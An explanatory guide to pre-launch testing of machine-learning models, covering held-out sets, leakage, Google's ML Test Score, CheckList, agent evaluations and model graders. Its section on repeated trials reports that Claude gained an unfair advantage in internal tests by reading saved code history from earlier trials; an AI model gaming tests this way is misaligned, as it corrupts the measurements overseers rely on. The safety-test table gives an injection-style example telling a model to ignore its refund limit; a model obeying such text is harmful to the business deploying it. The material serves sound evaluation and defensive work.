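# How machine learning teams test models before production launch

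## What does it mean to test a model before launch?

A team tests a machine learning model before launch to decide whether the new model (the candidate) should replace the one already in use (the incumbent). The team scores both on stored examples, usually tries the candidate on live requests, and then releases, reworks or drops it. Large companies do this often. According to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, the ride-hailing company had thousands of models in production in 2025 and retrained many of them daily or weekly.

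A model here is software that gets its behaviour from data. Google's beginners' course *What is Machine Learning?* contrasts two ways to predict rainfall. Programmers can write equations for the physics of the atmosphere, or they can feed a learning program enormous amounts of past weather data until it finds the mathematical relationship between weather patterns and rain. That learned relationship is the model. In supervised learning, the most widely used kind of machine learning, the data include the right answers, called labels. The course compares this to a student preparing with old exams that include the answers.

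An imaginary shop wants every customer message to reach the right team: billing, returns, deliveries or technical support. Staff have sorted many past messages by hand. A learning program uses those sorted messages to build a model that picks a team for each new message.

### Why ordinary software tests fall short

An ordinary software test pairs a fixed input with the output the programmer expects. If a function should return £4 postage for a two-kilo parcel, the test runs the function and checks for £4. Software engineers call the expected output an oracle, and *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a learned model has no oracle specified in advance. For example, the message "You charged me twice for the jacket I sent back" could belong to either billing or returns. The shop turned to machine learning because nobody could write down a rule for every such case. *Machine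 Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) quotes an older remark that people would have no reason to write the program if they already had the right answer.

Staff can label a sample of past messages with the right answers, but they can't label the messages customers will send tomorrow. The test therefore estimates how often the model is right on messages like those in the sample. The model will almost certainly make some errors, so a single wrong answer shows very little, even though it would fail an ordinary software test. The team also can't set a realistic pass mark without first experimenting. Some programmers write their tests before their code, but Google's *Production ML systems* points out that this is awkward for a model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, because a team can't write the test until it has found out what loss is achievable.

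Faults can also enter through the data. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) compares training to compilation, the step that turns source code into a runnable program, except that the source includes training data as well as code. *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* (Colyer) retells an example based on a real outage at Google. A team retrained a model every day on the previous day's queries. An upstream call that fetched data began to fail for some queries and returned the error code −1. The field was supposed to hold an integer, and −1 is one, so nothing crashed. The bad values entered the next day's training data, and the model got worse on the affected slice, or subset, of the data.

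A test of the code would not have caught the −1 in the outage, because −1 is a valid integer. Google responded by testing the data. Its pipelines compare how often each value occurs in different batches and alert engineers when any value's share shifts by more than a set amount, such as 1%. This check would have flagged the −1 immediately.

Ordinary software tests are still useful because most of the software around a model is conventional code and fails in the same ways as other code. One Google team that Breck and colleagues interviewed discovered that a completely untested thousand-line file was computing its model's inputs.

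### The route from training to release

Before training, the team sets aside some labelled examples, called the held-out set, to use only for testing. This is necessary because a model can score well on its training examples just by memorising them. Teams often reserve another portion, the validation data, for tuning the learning program's settings.

Offline evaluation comes next. The team runs the candidate on the held-out set and through the other checks in its evaluation suite, using only stored data so that users aren't affected. Some checks are gates, which stop a candidate unless its results meet stated conditions.

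The team then compares the candidate with the incumbent. Suppose the shop has 2,000 held-out messages. The incumbent sends 1,800 of them (90.0%) to the right team, and the candidate sends 1,816 (90.8%). The shop has to decide whether this result justifies launching the candidate.

The candidate makes 184 errors against the incumbent's 200, which is 8% fewer, but a different 2,000 messages might have put the incumbent ahead. The candidate may have corrected 16 of the incumbent's errors and changed nothing else, or it may have reached the same total by correcting 116 and making 100 new errors on messages the incumbent handled correctly. Its errors might also cluster in one language, or fall on fraud complaints where the incumbent's fell on address changes. Whether the candidate is better depends on the statistical rules for comparing two models and on what the shop stands to lose from each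 kind of mistake.

If a candidate model passes the comparison, teams usually test it on live traffic before it replaces the current model. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons to test online as well as offline: stored test data usually don't fully represent future data, offline tests miss some practical problems such as lost data and delayed calls, and offline tests can't measure business metrics such as click-through rates.

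In a shadow deployment, the candidate processes the same live requests as the incumbent, but users see only the incumbent's outputs. In 2025, Uber used shadow deployments for over 75% of its critical online use cases. Teams can safely detect slow responses and unexpected predictions this way, but they can't learn how users would react to the candidate's outputs. A canary release serves the candidate to a small share of traffic. At Uber, the system automatically reverts to the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use cross set thresholds during this stage. To measure the effect on users, a team can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the candidate or the incumbent.

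A person or a rule then determines whether to launch the candidate, based on the accumulated evidence. At full release, the candidate serves all the traffic and becomes the new incumbent. The old model stays available so that the team can return to it, which is called a rollback, if something goes wrong. Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise rollbacks in normal conditions, before they need one in an emergency.

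### Google's ML Test Score

Much of this route appears as a checklist in the ML Test Score, which Breck and four colleagues at Google drew up from experience with the company's production systems. *What's your ML Test Score?* (Sculley, 2016) had presented a rubric of that name at a workshop the year before. The published version has 28 tests in four groups of seven. Each test is a statement that should be true of the system, and the table shortens them. A "feature" is a measured property that a model takes as input.

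| | Data | Model | Infrastructure | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A schema records what each feature should look like | Colleagues review every model specification, and a repository stores it | Training is reproducible | Changes in upstream systems trigger a notice |
| 2 | Every feature helps | Offline measures correlate with online ones | Unit tests cover the model specification | Inputs match the schema |
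| 3 | No feature costs too much | The team has tuned all settings | An integration test covers the full pipeline | Training and serving compute the same feature values |
| 4 | Features obey project rules, such as a ban on using age | The team knows what an out-of-date model costs in quality | A quality check precedes serving | Models are not too old |
| 5 | The pipeline has privacy controls | No simpler model does better | Engineers can trace the computation on a single example | The model is numerically stable |
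| 6 | The team can add features quickly | Quality suffices on important slices | A canary precedes full serving | Speed and memory use have not worsened |
| 7 | Tests cover all feature code | The team has tested for inclusion | The team can roll back quickly and safely | Prediction quality on live data has not worsened |

A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting and distributing the results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each group of tests can earn at most seven points, and the final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for the model, 5.5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring therefore scores 1. Breck and colleagues warn that a system at this level may have "serious holes in reliability". They describe scores above 3 and up to 5 as fit for mission-critical systems, and anything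 higher as exceptional.

Six of the 28 tests directly concern launch. The pipeline integration test should run with every new release, because an error at one stage may appear only several stages later. The quality check before serving is the actual launch gate, where an automated system accepts or rejects the model. Breck and colleagues want it to use both a tight limit on the change from the previous version and a looser fixed threshold, because small losses can add up. For example, if each new version may lose at most 0.5 percentage points of accuracy against the last, six versions in a row can each lose 0.4 points and pass, lowering accuracy from 90.0% to 87.6%. A fixed minimum of 88% would block the sixth version.

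The slice test applies the same pair of limits to subsets of the data. Breck and colleagues give the example of a release that raises global accuracy by 1% but lowers accuracy for one country by 50%, a drop that the global average would hide. The canary test catches, among other things, a model that cannot load because it needs newer code than the production servers have. The rollback test checks that the team can return to the previous model. The remaining launch test checks whether offline metrics track the ones the business cares about, which a team can measure with a small A/B experiment on a deliberately degraded model. If users do not respond to a model that is known to be worse, an offline gain of 0.8 points may not matter much to them either.

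The score has a weakness as a launch rule because it gives all tests equal weight. Breck and colleagues chose this since priorities differ between teams, but it means a system could automate every infrastructure test except the quality check before serving, collect six points for that group, and still rate as exceptional if it scored as well in the other groups. The score measures how much testing machinery a team has, so a high score does not establish that a particular candidate is good. The evidence for the bands is also limited. Breck and colleagues calibrated them against internal Google systems and found that the bands matched other impressions of those systems, but they did not count failures at high-scoring and low-scoring teams.

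Interviews with 36 Google teams showed that using the list was far from routine. No single test on it was in place at more than 80% of the teams. Many teams ran canaries, mostly because their release tools made it easy. One team without such tools had tried a canary once and found it so painful that it would never run one again.

The checklist's ideas have since spread. Google's course now teaches the quality check with its two thresholds. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) describes a similar scheme at the travel company Booking.com, with partial and full credit. Its items include beating a simple baseline, confirming the benefit in an A/B test and being able to revert. Google's score is a minimum, but Booking.com's is an average over all 25 items, so a deployed system that nobody can revert loses only 2 points out of 100.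 Booking.com also sets maturity levels, each with its own list of requirements, which limits how far strength in one area can hide a gap in another. Uber's score combines four coverage rates, including the share of production models evaluated offline in the past 30 days and the share of deployments that went through a shadow run.

### Language models and agents

Suppose the shop replaces its router with a large language model, which generates text in response to written instructions called a prompt. The 2,000 labelled messages still work as a test if the model only names a team, but not if it also writes the reply to the customer, because many different replies would be acceptable. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping ordinary tests for the software around the model and judging the text by its meaning. Judging meaning requires a grader,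 which may be a program, another model or a person.

A reworded prompt needs testing even when the model is the same, because it also changes behaviour. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends much the same process as for a new model: comparing it with the previous version on the offline suite, exposing it to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if results decline. An update from the model's supplier also needs testing. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) ran the same prompts on several versions of Anthropic's Claude models. One version wrote JavaScript where another had written Python, and some added explanations to answers that were supposed to contain only code. A database function that passed every test one day failed one the next, with no announced change of version. The paper suggests that the supplier may have silently changed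 the model, though ordinary variation between runs could produce the same result.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested such gates by planting faults in a ticket-handling system and comparing each damaged version with the latest baseline on 60 support tickets from each of two datasets. When the researchers removed key safety instructions, the share of outputs that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points in one dataset and 93 in the other, and the gates blocked the release. The gates also blocked a version with a subtler fault that lowered compliance by only 2 percentage points in one dataset, or about one ticket in 60. A gate this sensitive would probably stop some harmless changes as well.

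An agent is a language model that calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Results also vary between runs, so one success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that completes a task 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding in three independent attempts in a row (0.75³).

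Agents are harder to test when their tasks take many steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, and argues that tests should examine the steps as well as the result. Anthropic is warier of testing the steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, and a test that requires a fixed sequence will fail them. The two positions are compatible if tests check the steps only for forbidden actions, such as issuing a refund without an identity check.

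Rollback gives less protection here than it does for a router. If the shop's agent can issue refunds, restoring the incumbent stops further mistakes but does not recover money already paid out. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to choose before deployment which of an agent's decisions a person must review before the agent carries them out.

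## What goes into an evaluation suite?

The shop's 2,000 held-out messages are a sample of ordinary traffic, so they include few rare messages and probably none of the tricks a hostile customer might try. A score on them also doesn't measure speed or cost. Teams therefore add other kinds of tests to the suite, each of which catches only some faults.

### The held-out set and data leakage

The simplest way to make a held-out set is to pick labelled examples at random. The score then estimates how well the model handles the mix of messages the shop was receiving when it collected the data. A time split instead trains the model on older messages and tests it on newer ones, for example training on January to October and testing on November and December. This is closer to real use, because after launch every message is newer than the training data. If the shop began selling furniture in November,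 a random split would put some furniture messages in the training data, so the score wouldn't show how well the model handles a new product. However, a time split tests the model on only one part of the year.

Either kind of split can suffer from data leakage, where the model benefits from information it would not have in real use. Suppose each stored message has a field for the refund amount, which the billing team fills in after dealing with the customer. A router trained with that field would identify billing messages easily in the test but do worse after launch, when the field is still empty as each message arrives. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers on errors in research that uses machine learning. The papers covered 17 fields and 329 affected studies, and all 20 described leakage.

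Some types of leakage matter much more than others. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and leaky versions of the same test on 2,047 datasets with yes-or-no labels. It measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Leak | How it could happen at the shop | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|---|
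| Preparing training and test data together | Scaling message lengths by an average that includes the test messages | Under 0.005 |
| Choosing settings by test score | Trying several versions of the model and reporting the best | 0.040 |
| Choosing a lucky run | Training one model from ten random starting points and reporting the best | 0.045 |
| Copies in both parts of the data | A customer sends the same complaint twice | Over 0.07 in extreme cases |
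| Random split of data that change over time | November's furniture messages appear in training | 0.023 |

Preparing the data together, the problem textbooks give the most attention, mattered least. The gain from lucky runs disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows, so it is mainly a danger for small test sets. The effect of copies depended on how easily a model can memorise single examples. The figure for time comes from only 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and the effect was close to zero on data that changed little over time. Roth tested tabular data and leaves text and images as an open question, so the numbers are a rough guide for a message router.

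Leakage can also favour the incumbent. If the shop draws a new random held-out set this year, the set may include messages that the incumbent trained on last year, which would make the candidate look worse by comparison. The shop can prevent this by checking the set against both models' training data. Even a clean set becomes less reliable if the team keeps using its score to make choices.

### Slices

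If 1% of the shop's messages are fraud complaints, the held-out set contains about 20 of them, and a single error moves the fraud score by 5 percentage points. To get a more reliable score, the shop has to label extra fraud messages, perhaps 300. It should report their score separately, because adding them to the main set would make fraud look far more common than it is.

Teams choose slices, such as a language, a product line or a group of customers, where they expect a model's performance to differ or where mistakes would do the most harm. Slice scores can reveal harm only in groups that the team has defined. A good score on a slice can also mislead, because the examples in it may be easy for reasons unrelated to the skill the team wants to test.

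Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that models can score well on a standard dataset and still mishandle negation in sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. They tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the film reviews in the dataset that contained a negation such as "not". BERT was right on 91.5% of these reviews and RoBERTa on 93.9%. On sentences built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of the time, but this rose to 30.2% when neutral words separated the negation from the praise. Part of the drop may come from moving from film reviews to airline comments, though the test sentences were simple. Many reviews that contain "not" also contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can classify them correctly without handling negation.

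### Behavioural tests and CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues built those sentences with CheckList, a method and tool they adapted from software testing. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling typos, names or negation, and writes up to three types of test for each.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. The shop could write the template "You charged me {twice / three times} for my {jacket / lamp / order}" and require the router to send every version to billing. Two phrases and three items make six messages, and longer lists make thousands.

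An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same. If the router sends "My parcel to Leeds never arrived" to deliveries, it should do the same when the city is Bristol.

A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. For example, adding "and I still have no tracking number" to a message should not lower the router's score for deliveries. Neither this test nor the invariance test needs labels, because each compares two outputs from the same model. The shop can therefore run both on thousands of messages that nobody has sorted.

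In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and found basic faults. On sentences like "The food is not poor", Microsoft's service failed 18.8% of the time, Amazon's 29.4% and Google's 54.2%. When the negation came at the end of the sentence, all three failed at least 90% of the time. Changing a place name altered Google's result for 20.8% of tweets.

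Microsoft's sentiment team then spent about five hours with the researchers. Although the service had many customers and the team routinely added examples to its tests after fixing a bug, the team found many faults it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience of language software spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated worth fixing, compared with 5.5 for those given the list of abilities and 6.2 for those given both the list and the templates. Most of the gain therefore came from a list of things to try, which takes almost no effort to copy. With six people in each group, these averages are imprecise.

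A failure rate on a template does not estimate how often real users will encounter the fault, because a router could fail every version of a sentence that customers almost never write. Passing is weak evidence when the tests are simple. The commercial services all treated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

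Later work extended CheckList's approach to large language models. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) describes CheckList as the start of a line of work that continued with HELM, a benchmark that scores language models on several measures, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Invariance and directional tests are examples of metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs keep an expected relation to each other when the input changes. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) implemented 36 such relations for four language tasks. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a summary of that work by one of its researchers, about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2 had an average failure rate of 18%, with some relations failing up to 80% of the time.

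Some of those failures were false alarms, because a small change of wording can change the meaning. If a test rewrites "You charged me twice for the jacket I sent back" as "I sent back the jacket you charged me twice for", a switch from billing to returns might be reasonable. A person has to read a sample of the failures before the team treats the failure rate as a measure of quality.

CheckList relies on people to write the tests. *AdaT$^2$* (2026) contrasts this with newer tools that generate tests for agents automatically, such as IntellAgent, which bases its tests on the policies in an agent's instructions.

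### Cases from past failures

Anthropic advises teams starting a suite for an agent to collect 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures in their bug tracker and support queue. This is enough early in development, when each change tends to have a large effect. Detecting smaller effects in a mature agent takes more tasks, and harder ones. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends that the team responsible for each production incident write a test for it, which then stays in the suite.

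These cases are realistic, and they stop a known fault from returning unnoticed. They cannot catch a fault that nobody has seen yet, as Microsoft's sentiment team discovered. Too many of them can also test the same thing. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on testing and running AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) points out that ten nearly identical formatting fixes cover less than a smaller, more varied set. Jarmak would include a case if its failure would have serious consequences, if it represents frequent work, or if it tests an interaction that the final answer alone cannot show, such as recovery from a failed command.

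### Safety tests

To design safety tests, a team starts from the harm it wants to prevent and works back to inputs that might cause it. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) does this for language models inside products such as clinical research platforms. The table adapts the paper's six risks to a shop whose model answers customers.

| Risk | Test | Example for the shop |
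|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing facts | Questions with facts that the answer must contain | The reply on returns must state the 30-day limit |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the model should refuse or redirect | A customer asks which painkiller to take after a fall from a stool |
| Leaks of private data | Invented personal details planted in the data, then attempts to extract them | No reply may contain the planted phone number |
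| Unfair treatment | Pairs of prompts that differ only in a personal attribute | The same complaint under two names should get equal help |
| Change over time | A fixed set of important cases, rerun after each change | A new model version must still refuse what the old one refused |
| Deliberate attack | Testers search for prompts that break the rules | A message tells the model to ignore its refund limit |

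Red teaming, the search for attacks, also supplies tests for the other rows. Zhou recommends reviewing the successful attacks and turning some of them into repeatable tests that later candidates must pass. Programs can run many of these checks, but people still need to judge subtle cases. For instance, a program that looks for words of refusal would pass a reply that apologises and then names a painkiller anyway.

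A safety suite also needs harmless requests, or a model that refuses everything will score perfectly. Anthropic had a similar problem when testing web search in its chatbot. The tests had to include both questions that needed a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that did not, such as who founded Apple. Otherwise, the model could have ended up searching for almost everything.

There is little evidence on how many incidents such a suite prevents. Zhou drew the framework from existing research and work on one clinical research product, has not compared results across organisations, and sets no pass marks. *LLM Readiness Harness* used tests with planted faults to show that such checks can detect missing safety instructions, but no suite can cover attacks that people have yet to invent.

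### Speed, cost and memory

A candidate model that gives better answers may still be too slow or expensive to use. With a fixed set of tasks, a team can record response times, errors and cost per task on every run. For language models, Anthropic also tracks tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, because suppliers usually charge by the token.

Average response times can hide slow responses. If 99 requests take 0.2 seconds each and one takes 6 seconds, the average is about 0.26 seconds, although one customer in a hundred waits much longer. Teams therefore often set limits on a high percentile, such as the time within which 99% of requests finish.

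Cost per attempt can mislead too. Suppose the current model costs 3p per attempt and resolves half of all requests, while the candidate costs 4p and resolves 80%. The current model then costs 6p per resolved request and the candidate 5p, even before counting the staff time spent on unresolved requests.

Memory matters most when the team runs the model on its own machines, since a candidate that needs more memory than a server has will not load. The team can check memory use offline, but offline measurements don't show how response times change when thousands of customers send messages at once.

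### Capability tests and regression tests

Anthropic separates capability tests from regression tests for agents. Capability tests cover tasks the agent still struggles with, and their pass rate should start low to leave room for measuring improvement. Regression tests cover tasks the agent already handles, and their pass rate should stay near 100%, so any drop is a warning.

Combining capability and regression tasks in one score can hide a decline in existing abilities. Suppose a suite has 50 capability tasks and 200 regression tasks. The current model passes 10 capability tasks and 198 regression tasks, for a total of 208. The candidate passes 20 and 190, for a total of 210. The candidate has the higher total, but it passes eight fewer of the tasks that customers already rely on.

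When an agent passes nearly all of its capability tests, those tests can no longer show improvement. The team can move them to the regression suite and write harder ones. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a company that makes code review software. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used short coding tasks, and the model had improved on longer ones. Qodo then built new tests that showed the improvement.

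### Repeated trials

Results vary between runs, so a regression test that passes once may fail the next time. If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent trials, its chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (pass@3) is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. Its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 0.9³, or 72.9%.

The right measure depends on the product. If a programmer will pick the best of three suggestions, only one has to work. If an agent issues refunds without supervision, every run has to succeed, and reporting pass@3 (the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds) could make an unreliable agent look almost perfect.

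An average success rate does not measure how consistent an agent is. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, while another always succeeds on 90 of them and always fails on the other 10. Both average 90% on a single try. If each agent tries every task three times, the first would succeed all three times on about 73 tasks, and the second on 90. The second agent is also easier to launch safely, because staff can handle the ten tasks it always fails.

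These calculations assume that one trial does not affect another. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the saved code history from earlier trials. Each trial should therefore start from a clean environment.

Strict rules also make grader errors matter more. With 50 tasks and three trials each, the grader makes 150 decisions. If it wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, a perfect agent has a 78% chance of at least one false failure (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). Jarmak says a larger suite needs either a very accurate grader or a rule, fixed in advance, for how many failures block the launch.

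*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, measures how much strong models' scores change when they must answer consistently. It has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. To pass a family under the strictest measure, a model must answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total.

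The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the strict measure, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors had occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would have passed only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The much higher actual average suggests the errors cluster in certain questions, as they do for the second agent above. A team could find many of these questions by adding variants and repeats to its own suite.

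The exam does not estimate how often these models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less relevant to a product that handles only text. However, Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 432 of the 544 prompts are private, which will make it hard for developers to train models on the answers.

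### Keeping the suite useful

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing the work of maintaining its suites and found it most effective for a dedicated team to own the shared software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks. At the shop, the returns staff would know which replies break the returns policy, and an engineer would make sure the tests run.

The suite should run whenever something changes that could affect the system's behaviour. Zhou lists a new model or supplier, an edited prompt, a new way of ranking search results, and a major update to the documents the model draws on. The last is easy to overlook. If the shop replaces its returns policy, the replies will change even though the model and prompt are the same. Jarmak also lists changes to an agent's tools and to the grader.

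Running the full suite after every small edit can be expensive, so Zhou suggests matching the tests to the size of the change. A new supplier might require the full suite and red teaming, while a minor prompt edit might need only the relevant tests. But someone has to judge in advance which changes are minor, and a short prompt edit can have wide effects. Anthropic also recommends running the suite on a schedule, which can reveal unannounced changes.

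A team should remove a case from the suite when the work it represents no longer exists or its expected answer is out of date. Suppose the shop used to send refunds above £50 to a manager and has raised the limit to £100. A test whose expected answer is to send a £60 refund to a manager is now wrong. Jarmak advises saving the corrected test as a new version, because editing the old one would make past and present scores look comparable when they are not. When many cases change, the team can run both the old and new sets for a while and report results on the cases they share.

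If a test that used to pass now fails, the cause may be the candidate model, the test case or the grader. Jarmak wants the team to find out which before it adjusts any pass mark. The team can start by rerunning the incumbent model on the same case. If the incumbent passes and the candidate fails repeatedly, the candidate is probably at fault. If the incumbent now fails as well, something else has changed, and Jarmak would hold the launch until the team knows what.

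When the production model fails a test case it used to pass, the team can check the saved versions of the case to see whether anyone edited it. The team can also regrade an old answer that passed. If the grader now rejects that answer, the grader has changed. If the grader still accepts it, the cause is more likely to be a change to the test environment, the documents or a supplier's hosted model. The team can run these checks only if it has kept the old answers and can still run the production model.

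Sometimes the test is faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After the company fixed these faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, the model scored 95%. Anthropic now advises writing a reference solution for each task to prove that a correct answer exists and that the graders accept it. If a strong model fails a task in all 100 of 100 trials, the task is usually broken.

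## Who or what grades open-ended answers?

The shop can't use stored labels to judge whether a written reply to a customer is good, so it has to choose a program, a language model or a person to grade the reply.

### Code, models and people

Code costs the least to run of any grader, and it grades the same answer the same way every time. It can check whether a refund appears in the database or whether a reply about returns contains "30 days". But it fails correct answers that its author didn't foresee, such as a reply that says "thirty days". Sometimes the code also contradicts the task's instructions. Anthropic describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark with instructions to reach a certain score, while the grading code required agents to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions got worse results than models that ignored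 them.

A model grader is a language model that judges an answer using grading instructions. It can assess whether a reply is clear or answers the customer's question. The method spread after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on a set of chat questions called MT-Bench. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five model graders and reported costs of about $0.001 per judgment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4.

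Human graders cost far more than models. *RAVEL* (2026) paid writing experts $10 to score nine AI-written texts. At these rates, grading 2,000 replies would cost the shop $2 to $30 with a model and about $2,200 with people, though this is a rough comparison because the tasks differ. Raters also need training. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) spent 218 hours and $10,528 on human rating, including 55 hours and $4,000 on calibration and training. Thumbs-up ratings from users cost almost nothing, but they can favour agreeable answers over accurate ones.

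Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever it works, with models where code is too rigid, and with people mainly to check the model graders. Descript, which makes video-editing software, started with hand grading and moved to model graders. Its product team writes the criteria, and people recheck the grades from time to time. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that Descript now gets results in under six hours for each model change.

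### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A team can give a grader a single answer and a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The shop's criteria might be that the reply states the right return limit, answers the question and doesn't promise a refund that the policy rules out. Anthropic suggests grading each criterion in a separate call and letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information.

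The other way is to show the grader the candidate's and the incumbent's answers to the same message and ask which is better. The win rate usually counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ comparisons

Suppose the candidate wins 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 140. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (40 + 70) ÷ 200, or 55%. Leaving out the ties would raise the rate to 40 ÷ 60, or 67%, and make a small advantage look large. The team should therefore report the number of ties beside the win rate.

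Because the order of the answers can affect the verdict, teams often run each comparison twice with the order swapped. If the two runs name different winners, they normally record a tie. If one run names a winner and the other is a tie, practice varies. Soumik counts this as a tie, while *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) counts it as a win. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) averages the two runs, which gives the winner 0.75. Teams should choose a rule before they see the results.

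A win rate doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. The candidate could win 60% of comparisons even if both models state the wrong return limit, so a gate that sets a minimum standard needs rubric scores.

### Checking a model grader against people

To validate a model grader, staff label a sample of answers without seeing the model's grades, and the team compares their labels with those grades. For example, the shop's staff might label 900 past replies.

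| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff say good | 736 | 64 | 800 |
| Staff say bad | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 756 | 144 | 900 |

The grader agrees with staff on 816 replies, or 90.7%. This sounds impressive, but a useless grader that passed every reply would agree on 88.9%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

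Staff call 88.9% of replies good and the grader passes 84%, so by chance both would pass a reply 74.7% of the time and both would fail it 1.8% of the time. Chance agreement is 76.4%, and kappa is (0.907 − 0.764) ÷ (1 − 0.764), or about 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the grader that passes everything gets, means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad replies. On a sample with equal numbers of each, the same grader would have a kappa of 0.72. The team should therefore also report the share of good replies the grader accepts (92% here) and the share of bad replies it rejects (80%). For a launch decision, the 20% of bad replies that it accepts may matter most.

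People disagree with each other too, which limits how much agreement a team can expect from a model. In Soumik's tests, the best grader matched human preferences 71.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.549. When Awuni and colleagues had two language researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, the two agreed on 66.5%, with a kappa of 0.482. The experts in *RAVEL* reached 0.71. The tasks differ, so the shop would need to measure agreement between its own staff before deciding whether 0.60 is good enough.

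A grader can agree with people without following the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of criteria for medical conversations while leaving the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases in one set and 32.2% in another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. The shop could run a similar check by hand on a few dozen replies.

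### How human criteria change

All of these checks use human labels as the standard, but people change their criteria as they read. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners building graders for a model that picked out names from tweets. Five of them added criteria and reinterpreted existing ones as they saw more outputs. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

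Later studies found similar changes. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts revised their criteria as they reviewed a chatbot's answers and a model grader's scores. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compared two waves of ratings by scientists and warns that a gain measured against the first wave might disappear when measured against the second. *RubricCraft* (2026) tries to find criteria earlier from differences between several attempts at the same task.

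Even with fixed criteria, raters are inconsistent. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, including 80 hidden repeats. One rater gave the same label on 61 of the repeats and the other on 67. One of them also called 5.6% of recent examples "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day.

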